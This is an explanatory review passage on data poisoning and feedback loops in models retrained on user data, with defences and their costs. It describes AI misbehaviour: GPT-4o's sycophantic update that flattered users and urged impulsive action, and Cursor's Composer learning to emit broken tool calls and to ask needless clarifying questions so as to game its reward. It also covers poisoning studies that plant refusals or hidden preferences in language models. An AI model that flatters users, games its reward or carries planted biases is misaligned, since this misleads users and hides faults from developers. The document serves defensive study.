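*When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) reviews later work, including models by Bai and colleagues and by Tripathy and colleagues. The first gives a condition under which collusion is unprofitable. In the second, bonuses or a temporary price freeze discourage drivers from logging off. These models assume that drivers know how the surge price works. An EU directive that member states must implement by December 2026 will require platforms to disclose the main parameters of their automated decisions, which might seem to make manipulation easier.

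Wang and Fielbaum's own experiment suggests that disclosure does not always have that effect. They simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, each a language model instructed to maximise its own income. The simulated drivers declined about 80 per cent of the platform's offers to move to another area, but only about 25 per cent when told its rules. Disclosure reduced the platform's profit by 3.7 per cent under one method of choosing the offers and did not reduce it under another. But the simulated drivers had no memory and did not plan together, so the simulation could not produce the kind of coordination seen at the airport.

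The same log-offs could become data poisoning if a platform also trained a model to forecast shortages from past evenings. The model might learn that drivers are scarce at the airport at ten o'clock and predict high fares there even on nights when everyone stays online. Uber does not publish enough about its algorithm for outsiders to rule out such training, but the documented behaviour can be explained without it.

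The evidence needed to determine whether a trained model changed varies by case. In most cases, a company has that evidence or could once have collected it.

| Case | What certainly changed | Did a trained model change? | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2017–18 | The labels that Google received | Unknown | Verdicts of successive filters on the same unrelated messages |
| CNN's app, 2017 | The number of one-star ratings | Not necessary for the effect | The method the stores used to rank apps |
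| Tay, 2016 | The bot's posts | Unknown, and some posts were repetition | A record of what Microsoft's software updated during the 16 hours |
| Malware variants | The files available to security companies | Unknown | Verdicts on other files before and after the next retraining |
| Ride-hailing | The number of drivers online and the fare | Not necessary for the effect | The pricing algorithm and the data it uses |

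### What practitioners report

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Asked which attack would affect their organisation most, 10 chose data poisoning, the most common answer, and 6 chose model stealing, the second most common. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, suggest that Tay's fame may explain the result, and a financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining its concern. However, nobody knows how much the model learned in Tay's case.

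The question was about potential harm, so the answers do not measure how often poisoning happens. The sample also does not represent industry as a whole, because it contained no start-ups, 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, and most were based in the United States or Europe. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with fraudulent emails and ordinary malware.

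Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Twenty-four (17.3 per cent) said that somebody had circumvented their AI systems, but most of their descriptions were vague or concerned other problems, such as data breaches. Only five described attacks on machine learning, and two of those described poisoning. One of the two wrote only that systems had been retrained to give false outputs. The other reported that a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. Unlike ordinary users, these employees had direct access to the labels.

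Another participant described an accident that looked like poisoning. A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than its predecessor, which affected its release. The VirusTotal case also involved an unusual number of samples from one family entering a shared supply of data, so an investigator who did not know about the faulty filter might well have blamed an attacker.

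Two reports among 139 people amount to 1.4 per cent. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.2 and 5 per cent. But the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, and the sample leaned towards English speakers in richer countries. Up to 35 participants may have been academics with no industry experience, which could make attacks seem rarer than they are. On the other hand, people who had encountered an attack may have been more willing to answer.

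*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey of 271 practitioners, 70 of whom completed only part of the questionnaire. Of all participants, 71.6 per cent said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6 per cent said that third parties did. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often overestimates attackers' capabilities. Most of the poisoning studies they considered assumed that an attacker could alter between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, which few participants' circumstances would allow.

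These figures provide little information about production data. A shop that keeps its order database private could truthfully answer that third parties have no access to its training data, although every customer adds a record by placing an order. The questionnaire included a question about what fraction of the data came from public sources such as the internet, but none about whether the organisation retrained on what its users did. The two earlier surveys do not report this either, so none of the three shows how many organisations are exposed to manipulation through their users' actions.

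The 2023 survey also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered so evenly around 50 that the researchers considered them uninformative and left them out of the analysis. This is a serious gap, because a low number of reported attacks is reassuring only if people would notice an attack.

### Why public cases are few

Companies have little reason to announce that someone has manipulated their models, because the news may alarm customers and details of a successful campaign could help the next attacker. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, that there were still no practical standards for reporting and collecting AI security incidents, even though laws requiring reports were on the way. The EU's AI Act now contains a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems,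 a category that would not normally include spam filters or music recommenders. Lawmakers have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

A company can disclose only the manipulation it has recognised. A login from an unfamiliar place may reveal a stolen password, but when a rival cancels orders to manipulate a model, each record is genuine and the change in the next model resembles concept drift. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists attacks on a model's integrity among the incidents for which organisations lack clear ways to detect the attack, identify the attacker or repair the damage.

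The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that proceeds in small steps. They are writing about AI agents, but the rival who takes twelve months to reach the shop's threshold could benefit too. By then the shop may have deleted the early sign-in records that could have linked the accounts, even if it still has the orders.

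Intent is also hard to prove. Somebody who marks an unwanted advertisement as "not spam" may have clicked the wrong button, and a customer who cancels three orders may have changed their mind. Large numbers of similar actions make coordination more likely, but they do not identify who organised it. Bursztein warns against assuming that the person who benefits is responsible, because Google had seen attackers add fake likes to other people's content to cover their tracks or get innocent users punished. Uber denied Lyft's accusation, even though it was specific.

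There may also be few public cases because there are few attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies that found attackers strongly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. A criminal who can log in to a bank account does not need to spend months retraining the bank's fraud detector. But those studies also depend on attacks that somebody noticed, and victims are much more likely to notice a stolen password than a gradual change in a model.

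The number of known cases cannot distinguish between these explanations without an estimate of the fraction of manipulations that become public. Ten public cases would imply twenty manipulations if half became public, and ten thousand if only one in a thousand did. Nobody has measured that fraction for systems that retrain on production data, so the lack of reports is not evidence that these systems are safe or that attackers are manipulating them on a large scale.

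## Loops that went wrong without an attacker

Companies rarely publish what manipulation did to their models, but OpenAI and the company behind the coding tool Cursor have both described how ordinary users' reactions pushed a model in a direction its developers did not want. Neither company blamed an attacker. Both cases show that, in real products, user reactions can change how a model treats everybody and release checks can miss the change. An attacker would rely on both, but would also have to choose the direction of the change. In these cases, the direction came from preferences that many users shared, or from mistakes in how the developers processed their records.

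### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. OpenAI's first, short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

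In the reinforcement-learning stage of such updates, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part", so the ratings probably contributed but have not been shown to be the only cause.

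OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose training scores every answer by a weighted average of two signals. A candid answer gets 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w*, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*,

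that is, when *w* is greater than 1/3. One change that gives the ratings a weight of 20 per cent leaves the candid answer ahead, and so does a second change of the same size on its own. Together they raise the weight to 40 per cent, and training starts to favour flattery.

Pooling ratings from many people does not prevent this, because it preserves any bias that users share. Suppose people approve of 60 per cent of flattering answers and 55 per cent of candid ones. Chance could easily hide that difference in a hundred ratings of each kind of answer, but not in a million of each, where training can exploit it reliably.

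The release checks had a similar weakness. OpenAI's tests on stored questions generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. But such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which had also become a training signal, so a good result on that measure shows that training achieved its aim but not whether the aim was right. The other measures, users' preferences between two answers and their usage patterns, also depend on what people enjoy.

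Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. It said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, where some testers were more worried about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), contradicts this account. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the model's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it because users in the A/B test had come back more often. If that is right, one of the checks did find the problem, and the company's mistake was to give the A/B test result more weight.

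There is no evidence in this case that an outsider could have steered the model in a different direction. Users may have rated answers the same way in April as in March, because the change was in how OpenAI used their ratings. It mainly affected how readily the model agreed with people, not which facts it knew. Somebody who wanted ChatGPT to recommend a particular company could not have relied on a preference that users already shared.

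The preference for flattery remained after OpenAI removed the update. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's figure that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT partly to cut excessive flattery, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*.

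### The records Cursor threw away

Cursor is a program for writing code with the help of AI models. SpaceX bought the company behind it in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. One of its models, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrained Composer on its users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens (short units of text that a language model processes) from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into reward signals. It then adjusts the model's parameters, tests the new version and releases it if the results are not significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.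 Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data come from the version that Cursor is adjusting. Older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured commands to read a file or run a program. The software cannot carry out an invalid call. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

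A fault in the selection rule is enough to explain this behaviour, which Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate. Suppose an attempt earns +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and the model succeeds at a type of task one time in five. Its attempts then earn −0.6 on average, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all its possible actions must add up to 1, so some other action becomes more likely. Most alternatives also earn a negative reward when they fail, but a broken call never does, because the selection rule removes the record before training. The model can therefore learn to break its calls without ever receiving a reward for it.

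Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If each broken call earns −1, a real attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

The fraud detector that blocks a payment also keeps the payment's outcome out of its training data, but training does not reward it for doing so. At Cursor, training favoured the behaviour that kept failures out of the data. This risk exists whenever a model's output can trigger a rule for selecting training data, even one that removes only records that look useless.

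The second failure came from the reward, which Cursor based partly on the edits Composer made. Code that the model did not write could not earn a negative score, so Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never began to favour editing again, however frequent the questions became. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the behaviour.

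A test for the opposite failure can easily miss this kind. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test for over-eager editing in which the model gets questions it should answer without changing any code. A model that had almost stopped editing would score very well on this test.

### What the reported gains measure

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, retraining on user reactions made the agent's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent and response times by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no starting values or margins of error for these figures.

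Even with that information, a higher rate of lasting edits would not by itself show that the model had improved, because a model can also raise the rate by attempting fewer risky edits. Suppose 80 of 100 requests call for routine edits, of which users keep 95 per cent, and 20 call for risky ones, of which they keep half. If the model attempts all of them, users keep 86 per cent of its edits. If it asks a question instead of making each risky edit, they keep 95 per cent but get ten fewer useful changes. Nothing suggests that Cursor's gain arose this way, and the drop in messages expressing dissatisfaction is some evidence against it.

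Cursor had earlier used a similar loop for Tab, a model that suggests what a programmer might type next and that handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor said that most other developers of language models trained on fixed data sets or paid people to label data. Jain reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both are relative changes over the same amount of typing, users accepted about 1 per cent more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01). Tab therefore seems to have withheld mostly unwanted suggestions, whereas Composer's questions replaced edits that users had asked for.

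### Whether real users expose cheating

Reward hacking means that a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues concede that training on a live product increases this risk, because the model can exploit any fault in how the company collects data or calculates rewards, but they argue that it also makes reward hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score, whereas real users want to get their work done and will react badly if the model doesn't help, so each attempt to cheat becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns a higher reward is by definition a better model.

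The whole argument depends on the condition in that last step, and neither of Cursor's own examples met it. A programmer whose request ended in a broken tool call was presumably displeased, but Cursor discarded the record, so that displeasure could not correct the model. Jackson and colleagues say they discovered the problem with clarifying questions through monitoring, not complaints. They do not say how they found the broken calls.

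Developers can also discover such behaviour by monitoring training that involves no real users. Cursor trained Composer 2 by reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks and watched for unexpected behaviour. During training, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments and to rely on the terminal (where it types commands) for everything. Cursor says it sometimes added rewards to correct such behaviour. Real users supply information that a simulation lacks, but someone still has to notice the problem and work out which part of the training caused it.

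Another difficulty with the argument is that users can want the wrong thing. OpenAI's users seemed to like the flattering version in the A/B test, so their reactions hid the fault. A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 provides more systematic evidence. According to Tom's Guide, it found that 11 models sided with people describing personal dilemmas 49 per cent more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right, so a reward that captured their preferences perfectly would have made the models worse advisers.

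Cursor's argument is stronger for code than for personal advice, because flattery cannot easily convince a user that a crashing program works. But users can judge only what they notice. Code that skips a security check may run without errors and stay in the project for years, and a measure of lasting edits would count it as a success. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user returns, so users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Their reactions should then be clearer, but there will be fewer of them.

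The argument also depends on users trying to get something done. Someone who deliberately misuses ratings isn't trying to do that, but their reactions would look like anyone else's. Cursor's loop needs large batches because the signal is noisy, so one person's reactions should normally have little effect. However, the company is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. If each version learned mainly from its own users, a manipulator in a small group would supply a much larger share of the data. With a five-hour cycle, they could also see the same day whether an attempt had worked, whereas the shop's rival has to wait a month.

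### A simulated hospital

In a hospital, a prediction can change the outcome itself, whereas at OpenAI and Cursor user reactions affected the model's rewards. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a model that uses data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die. If the model wrongly predicts death and doctors believe it, they might give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient might die as a result. The next training set then records the death, which makes the prediction look correct. Wrongly predicting survival does not change the label in this scenario, because a patient who would die despite treatment still dies.

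The researchers used 31,269 records from one American hospital, with a death rate of about 10 per cent. They first set the model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 20 per cent, meaning that it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of survivors. In the simulation, whenever doctors trusted a false alarm, the researchers changed the patient's label from "survived" to "died". They then retrained the model and reset the threshold to give the same false positive rate on the combined old and new records.

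A simplified version shows why the reset fails. Of 1,000 new patients, 100 would die anyway and 900 would survive, and the model wrongly flags 180 of the survivors. If doctors always trust it, the hospital records 280 deaths and 720 survivors, none of whom the model flagged. On paper, the false positive rate is now zero. Engineers who want 20 per cent, and who use only these records, set the threshold so that the model flags another 144 patients like those 720. The model would then flag 324 of every 900 patients who could survive, or 36 per cent. If its ranking of patients stays the same, the true rate after *k* resets is

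1 − 0.8^(*k*+1).

This gives 49 per cent after two resets and 59 per cent after three, while the records show 20 per cent after each reset. In the actual simulation, the older records slowed the rise, but with full trust the rate still grew without control. Leaving the threshold unchanged made the effect larger.

AUC, a common measure of accuracy, did not reveal the problem. It measures how well a model ranks patients who die above those who survive, and in one test it stayed stable while the false positive rate kept rising. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but its threshold for predicting death was wrong. Something similar may have happened in Dolejš and colleagues' experiment, where the malware detector's threshold shifted while its ranking hardly changed.

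A better warning sign is that the model appears to improve. Suppose it originally flags 70 of the 100 patients who would die anyway. After the 180 false alarms have turned into recorded deaths, it seems to have caught 250 of 280 deaths, or 89 per cent, up from 70 per cent. Adam and colleagues therefore propose testing whether the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted has risen since its release. They measured how many new patients the test needed before it detected the loop, and what the false positive rate was by then.

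| Initial false positive rate | Original training records | New patients before detection | False positive rate at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 25.4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 440 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 26.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 45.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 19.2% |

The size of the original training set mattered most. A hundred records contain only about ten deaths. At an initial rate of 20 per cent and with full trust, thirty new patients add about three genuine deaths and five false ones, so more than a quarter of all recorded deaths are false. With a thousand original records, the few false deaths among twenty new patients make up about 3 per cent of recorded deaths. As with the shop's cancellations, the false records' share of the rare outcome matters more than their share of all the data.

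The false positive rate rose fastest when the model learned only from the latest batch, and slowest when the original records stayed in the training set. Retraining on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research had found it the best way to adapt when the hospital changed its record system. Without the loop, a model that the researchers kept updating ranked patients much better than one they never updated, but with the loop it ranked them worse.

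Less trusting doctors slowed the rise considerably. The researchers also let trust fall as the model's false positive rate on the original training records rose. This helped with one kind of model but not with a random forest. The forest's threshold rose so much that it made fewer errors on the old records, so the simulated doctors trusted it more even as it got worse on new patients.

Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. If clinicians fully trust the model, every patient who would have survived but is wrongly flagged dies, and no real hospital would allow that to continue. Many medical warnings are also meant to prevent the outcome they predict. When they succeed, as with the hotel's calls to guests, a correct warning looks like an error, and retraining can teach the model not to flag similar patients.

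*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci et al., 2025) studied that effect for CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital since 2020 when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented harm, then used the results to simulate retraining. In the scenario closest to what they observed, alerts saved 10 per cent of flagged patients. Each retraining changed the model's AUC by less than 2 per cent, but the losses added up over time.

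Removing every patient who triggered an alert and then stayed well appeared to reduce the damage, but it also removes the genuine false alarms. The model needs those records to learn when an alert is unnecessary, so retraining without them could make it raise too many alerts.

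## Tests of defences and what they cost

Defences against deliberate manipulation often discard honest data or delay what the model learns, which harms the organisation even when nobody attacks. The attempt to clean the Toronto hospital's data had a similar drawback, because it would also have removed records the model needed. Researchers have measured the benefits and drawbacks of some defences in simulations, while the case for others rests mainly on practitioners' advice.

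### Limits on each user's influence

Bursztein advises engineers to stop any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. They can limit how many examples each user contributes, or give each further example from the same user less weight. Bursztein gives no figures for how well this worked at Google, but the shop's example illustrates the likely effect.

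Suppose every genuine customer places one order a month. Without a limit, the rival can place all 33 false orders from a single account. If the shop trains on only one order per account, the rival needs 33 accounts. A decaying weight is less strict. If an account's second order counts half as much as its first, the third a third as much, and so on, 15 orders from one account count as 3.3 orders, so the rival could reach the threshold with ten accounts and 150 orders.

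The rival now has to find accounts as well as place orders, but it can buy accounts from criminals. According to Bursztein, the widespread use of limits on how often an account or IP address can act is a major reason why black markets in both are so active. The shop could count everyone who shares a phone number or delivery address as one customer. This would have caught the 22 accounts that Lyft described, but it would also merge genuine customers who live in the same building.

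Limits on how much data each account can contribute also discard genuine data. If 300 customers place the 400 genuine orders, counting only one order per customer leaves 300, and a rival with enough accounts then needs only 25 false orders instead of 33. A limit may also do nothing against real people who coordinate, since each music fan in Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's scenario could change just one playlist.

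### Labels that are harder to fake

The shop could instead make each false cancellation more expensive. With a cancellation fee of 50 rupees, the rival would pay 1,650 rupees to cross the threshold, but the 32 genuine customers who cancel would pay a total of 1,600 rupees every month. A fee therefore works best where honest people rarely cause the outcome the attacker has to fake.

Another approach is to confirm users' reports before acting on them. Bursztein recommends checking whether feedback is authentic and combining it with other signals before it leads to a penalty. For example, a site could ask a reviewer to look at a reported picture before removing it. This protects the person who posted the picture, but a false report can still become a label in the next training set unless engineers apply the same check there.

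Waiting can also improve labels if someone other than the attacker will correct them. Stripe's sixty-day delay relies on cardholders to do this, but it also means learning about new kinds of fraud later. Waiting would not help the shop, because the rival's cancellations really happened and nobody will correct them.

### Removing suspicious records

Engineers can try to filter false records out of the stored data before training. The simplest filters look for outliers, or records unlike most of the others. Paladini and colleagues tested two such filters on their simulated bank. One used a neural network that learns to reconstruct ordinary records and does badly on unusual ones, and the other measured how far each record lay from its neighbours. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the filters' effect on average losses ranged from a 32 per cent fall to a 46 per cent rise, with no consistent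 benefit. The researchers put the swings down to the random choice of victims. The attacker had picked amounts and times that matched each victim's habits, so the frauds weren't outliers.

A filter can also select records by their effect on the model. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* describes one such technique, Reject on Negative Impact, which removes records that lower the model's accuracy. In the shop, however, a false cancellation would raise the estimate from 8 to about 8.2 per cent, just as a genuine one for the same type of order would. A filter strict enough to reject the false cancellation would therefore reject the genuine one too.

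Many filters need trusted data for comparison. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way of cleaning poisoned data, reports that several existing methods use between 100 and 1,000 examples that someone has verified as clean. Another, De-Pois, uses a fifth of the training data by default, or 10,000 images in a standard collection of small pictures. Its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrinks towards 0.5 per cent. A fifth of the shop's monthly orders would be 20,000, and staff would have to check whether each one was placed in good faith.

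Filters that need no trusted data have done poorly. *SAGE* cites an evaluation of five criteria for selecting clean images. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Such filters also tend to discard a lot of clean data. *SAGE* suggests using verified examples of both poisoned and clean data, which investigations of past incidents produce, but this is less helpful to an organisation that has never recognised an attack.

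Filters have similar problems with language models. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 training examples, 1 per cent of them poisoned to make a model refuse certain requests. The filter removed the examples that were hardest for the model to learn, on the theory that models learn clean examples faster. Removing half of the data eliminated 48 per cent of the poisoned examples, so about 1 per cent of the remaining data was still poisoned. The researchers suspect that the poisoned examples were easy to learn because the model could already refuse requests.

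In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences that work on the data before training. The poisoned examples gave a model a hidden liking for a chosen country, religion or politician without openly mentioning the target. None of the defences reliably stopped the attack. The filters in the main test caught less than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told a filtering model exactly how the attack worked. One basic filter flagged between 4.1 and 5.1 per cent of poisoned examples and 3.6 per cent of clean ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Having another model reword every answer weakened the effect in many cases but did not remove it.

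The same kinds of filter removed every poisoned example in some simpler attacks, including one that relied on a conspicuous trigger word, so filtering is still useful against attackers who make no effort to hide. Draganov and colleagues' attacker had far more control than a chatbot user has, because in most of the tests every training example was poisoned. The strength of the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas in Souly and colleagues' experiments the number of poisoned documents mattered more. An attacker who supplies only a small share of ratings might so find this kind of manipulation much harder.

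### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues got better results by training the bank's model on artificial examples of disguised fraud. Before each retraining, they took random genuine transfers and changed the details that a thief could not easily match, such as the recipient's account and the customer's internet address. They kept the amount and time, which a thief would copy from the victim's habits. They then ran the altered transfers through the model. When it accepted one, they replaced the original in the training data with the altered version, labelled as fraud.

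The table shows how average losses changed, compared with an undefended bank that also retrained every two weeks. Each figure is an average over the attacker's three strategies.

| Bank's model | Attacker knew nothing about it | Attacker knew attributes and schedule | Attacker knew everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning (random forest plus a neural network that flags unusual transfers) | −6% | −56% | −24% |
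| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| Support vector machine (draws a boundary between the two classes) | −91% | −86% | −73% |
| XGBoost (adds trees that correct earlier ones) | −99% | −100% | −76% |

The active-learning model benefited least, with losses falling by an average of 6 per cent. When a cautious attacker with no knowledge of the model attacked it, losses rose by 31.89 per cent. The paper's introduction says losses fell by 31.89 to 95.55 per cent in harder cases, but the detailed results show the 31.89 per cent as an increase. The average reduction of 6 per cent may be due to chance, since the choice of victims alone seems to have changed losses by more than that in the tests of outlier filters.

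The defence reduced the bank's losses to a fully informed attacker by between 18.12 and 84.26 per cent, depending on the model and the attacker's strategy. The bank never caught this attacker, who tested every transfer on an exact copy of its model and submitted only those that passed. Losses fell because fewer profitable transfers could pass, but the attacker still took between 64,540 and 377,757 euros.

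The defence also increased the number of false alarms by between 13.37 and 82.72 per cent, depending on the model. Without it, the models wrongly flagged between 4 and 9 per cent of genuine transfers. A model that wrongly flagged 5 per cent would have raised about 8,400 false alarms in the two months of test data, and the defence would have added between about 1,100 and 7,000 more. Each false alarm could lead to a frozen account or a phone call from the bank.

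These results probably overstate how well the defence works. The researchers knew which details their simulated attacker would copy and used that knowledge to build the artificial frauds. They also chose how many to add by checking which setting best recognised transfers from their own fully informed attacks, while keeping false alarms below twice the original number. A bank would have no examples of the attack it was trying to prevent. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that the method stops the first frauds better than later ones, when some false records are already in the training data. Blocking the first attempts can still prevent much of the poisoning, because a blocked fraud never enters the training set as a legitimate transfer.

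### Training methods that resist false records

Engineers can also accept that some false records will get through, and change how the model learns from them. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) observes that defences against poisoning usually reduce its effect without eliminating it, and that they also make the model less accurate.

Bose and colleagues give a simple example of regularisation, in which a model estimates an average and a penalty pulls its estimate towards zero. If the strength of the penalty is σ, the estimate settles at the average of the incoming data divided by 1 + σ. Suppose the true average is 0.5, and an attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the records always submits 1. Without the penalty, the attack raises the estimate by 0.025, to 0.525. With σ = 0.25, the attack raises it by only 0.02, but the estimate is 0.4 when nobody attacks.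 The penalty alone therefore causes an error of 0.1, which is larger than the error the attack causes without it. If the true average were 0, the penalty would cause no error in the absence of an attack.

Bose and colleagues choose settings that minimise the ordinary error plus κ times the guaranteed upper limit on the harm an attacker can do, where κ reflects how much accuracy the engineers will give up for safety. They don't know the genuine data in advance, so they average this sum over a range of similar problems. If the real system differs from those problems, the chosen settings may protect it too little or reduce its accuracy too much.

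Preference tuning needs protection against false verdicts, in which somebody rates the worse of two answers as better. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 attack that got past conventional defences by reversing only 0.3 per cent of the verdicts. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose removing the *K* pairs of answers that could do the most damage, where *K* is the largest number of reversed verdicts the developers expect. Developers do not need to know which verdicts are false, because in the simple models the paper analyses, reversing the verdict on a pair changes its contribution to training by a fixed amount that they can calculate beforehand.

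An invented example shows how removing influential pairs can weaken the guarantee. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and at most 100 false verdicts. Training calculates its next step from a sum over the pairs. Reversing any of the 100 most influential pairs changes that sum by 1, and reversing any other pair changes it by at most 0.5. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average by at most 100/10,000, or 0.010. If the developers remove the 100 most influential pairs, the attacker can shift the average of the rest by at most 50/9,900, about 0.005. But removing honest pairs also shifts the average, and the paper's simple bound on that shift is (50 + 100)/10,000, or 0.015. The guaranteed limit on the total shift is then about 0.020, twice the limit without a defence.

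The simple bound includes the full effect of the most influential pairs, so it can never be lower than the undefended limit. The actual loss from removing pairs is smaller if they would have taught the model much the same as the others. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee cannot be used to rank methods or predict which will work best. In their experiments on three datasets of human preferences, removing pairs helped most when the false verdicts were concentrated among the influential ones. Giving those pairs less weight instead of removing them kept more of the honest information. The theory covers only simple models, and the experiments with more complex ones are preliminary.

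Training a model on data from a longer period slows manipulation, but it also slows the model's adaptation to genuine changes. Paladini and colleagues simulated a bank that gave a six-month-old transfer 37 per cent of the weight of a new one, to keep up with customers' changing spending. This weighting also gave the attacker's latest frauds more influence than older honest records.

### Checks before release

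Engineers can still refuse to release a new version that false records have influenced. Bursztein recommends testing new versions on a fixed set that includes known attacks as well as normal content. Engineers can also run the old and new versions on the same live traffic while only the old version's decisions take effect, which Bursztein calls a dark launch.

A broad test can easily miss a narrow change. The evening orders that the rival targets make up 0.4 per cent of the shop's 100,000 monthly orders, so a representative test set of 10,000 contains 40 of them. If the new version wrongly demands prepayment for all 40, the overall error rate rises by at most 0.4 percentage points, and a release check that tolerates a rise of half a point would pass it. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that standard evaluations of chatbots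 can similarly miss biases that enter through manipulated feedback.

A dark launch gives a clearer comparison because both versions score the same orders, so the result does not depend on who later cancels. In the shop, the average score would rise by less than 0.03 points, but the score for the targeted type would rise by seven. Engineers would see this if they grouped the changes by type of order, but they have to choose the groups, and a manipulator can target a combination of attributes that nobody has thought to check.

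Slow manipulation can get past checks that compare each version only with the previous one. In the example of a twelve-month training window, the rival adds 33 false orders a month, and the estimate rises by 0.5 to 0.7 points with each release. If engineers allow changes of up to one point between releases, all twelve versions pass, even though the twelfth is seven points higher than the version from a year earlier. O'Reilly's proposals include checking predictions against an older, trusted model, which must itself remain secure and unchanged, and sending large differences to human analysts.

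Genuine changes add up over a year too, so a comparison with an old version produces many differences unrelated to manipulation. Someone has to investigate them, for example by asking the courier whether deliveries in the district have become less reliable. The engineers also have to replace the trusted version eventually. If they simply replace it with last month's model, they may make the manipulated version their new standard.

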